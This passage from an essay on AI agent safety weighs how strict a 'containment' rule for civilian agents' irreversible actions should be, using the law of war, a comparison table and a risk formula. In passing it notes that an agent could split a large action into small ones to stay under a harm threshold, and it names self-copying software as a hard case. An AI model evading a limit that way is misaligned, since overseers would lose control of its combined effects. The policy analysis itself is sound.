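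The legal limit is also relative, because it depends mainly on proportionality. A ban on all uncontainable effects would therefore go further than the law of war does. The rule also concerns what an attacker can limit in advance, so it offers little guidance on recall.

Public discussion of these rules and AI seems to be mostly about military systems. Few, if any, people seem to have applied the rule on effects to civilian agents. Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* raises the question of whether the law has fallen behind if a military can carry out 1,000 hypothetically lawful strikes in a day and kill thousands of civilians. The same problem would affect civilian agents, which may take millions of small actions, because a rule applied to one action at a time can miss their combined effect.

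The analogy therefore supports the modest conclusion that hitting the right target does not guarantee acceptable effects, and that someone has to consider those effects before release. The law of war cannot determine how strict the limit should be for civilian agents.

### Three forms of the requirement

A containment rule could forbid every action whose effects can't be contained, require more containment as the possible harm grows, or make containment one factor among several. These versions would lead to different decisions about the same actions.

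| | Email to a customer | Urgent public warning | Release of self-copying software |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Absolute bar** | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden unless someone can stop or recall it |
| **Rising threshold** | Allowed | Allowed once a person approves | Forbidden unless someone can bound or stop it |
| **One factor among several** | Allowed | Allowed if the benefits are large enough | Allowed if the benefits are large enough |

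An absolute bar is the easiest requirement to state but the hardest to work under, because it also rules out effects people want. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* points out that an agent forbidden to make its starting state unreachable could never break eggs to make an omelette, even for someone who wanted one. An absolute bar makes more sense where nothing needs to leave the sandbox, as in many hacking tests of unreleased models.

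Treating containability as one factor is more flexible. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades an agent's actions by whether someone can reverse them, whether they reach other people, and whether they give anyone new access. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) would put an insurer-style price on actions, such as payments or sent messages, that change outside systems in ways the agent cannot freely and immediately reverse by itself. An agent could still take an irreversible action if it was worth the price. But with this approach, a low estimate of harm can cancel out irreversibility, as it does in GuardedAct's formula for repairing online services.

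A rising threshold would demand stronger containment as the worst plausible harm grows. One simple version limits the chance of an uncontained failure to

maximum chance = tolerated loss ÷ worst plausible harm.

If a company tolerates an expected loss of $10 per action and has no way to contain failures, an action that could do $100 of harm can fail up to 10% of the time. An action that could do $1 million of harm can fail at most once in 100,000 times. To show by testing alone that an agent is that reliable, the company would need about 300,000 trials without a failure. It would usually be easier to remove the agent's access, delay the action or have a person approve it. As the potential harm grows, accuracy becomes harder to demonstrate, so containment becomes the more practical way to keep the expected loss within the limit.

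The threshold still relies on an estimate of harm, but it uses the worst plausible harm rather than the expected harm. It also has to apply to the total harm across actions, or an agent could stay under it by splitting a large action into small ones. The formula also treats a $1 million loss as only 10,000 times as bad as a $100 loss. According to *Metis AI*, the philosopher Hans Jonas argued in 1979 that people should give disproportionate weight to catastrophe when consequences are irreversible. Applying his argument would make the limit stricter for the largest harms.

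Of the three, the rising threshold best fits the arguments on both sides. It allows ordinary emails and urgent warnings, but does not exempt an agent on the basis of a good test record alone. Under this rule, an agent could publish a file of public bus timetables without further checks, but would need a delay or a person's approval to publish one containing customers' addresses, even if its user had asked for exactly that.
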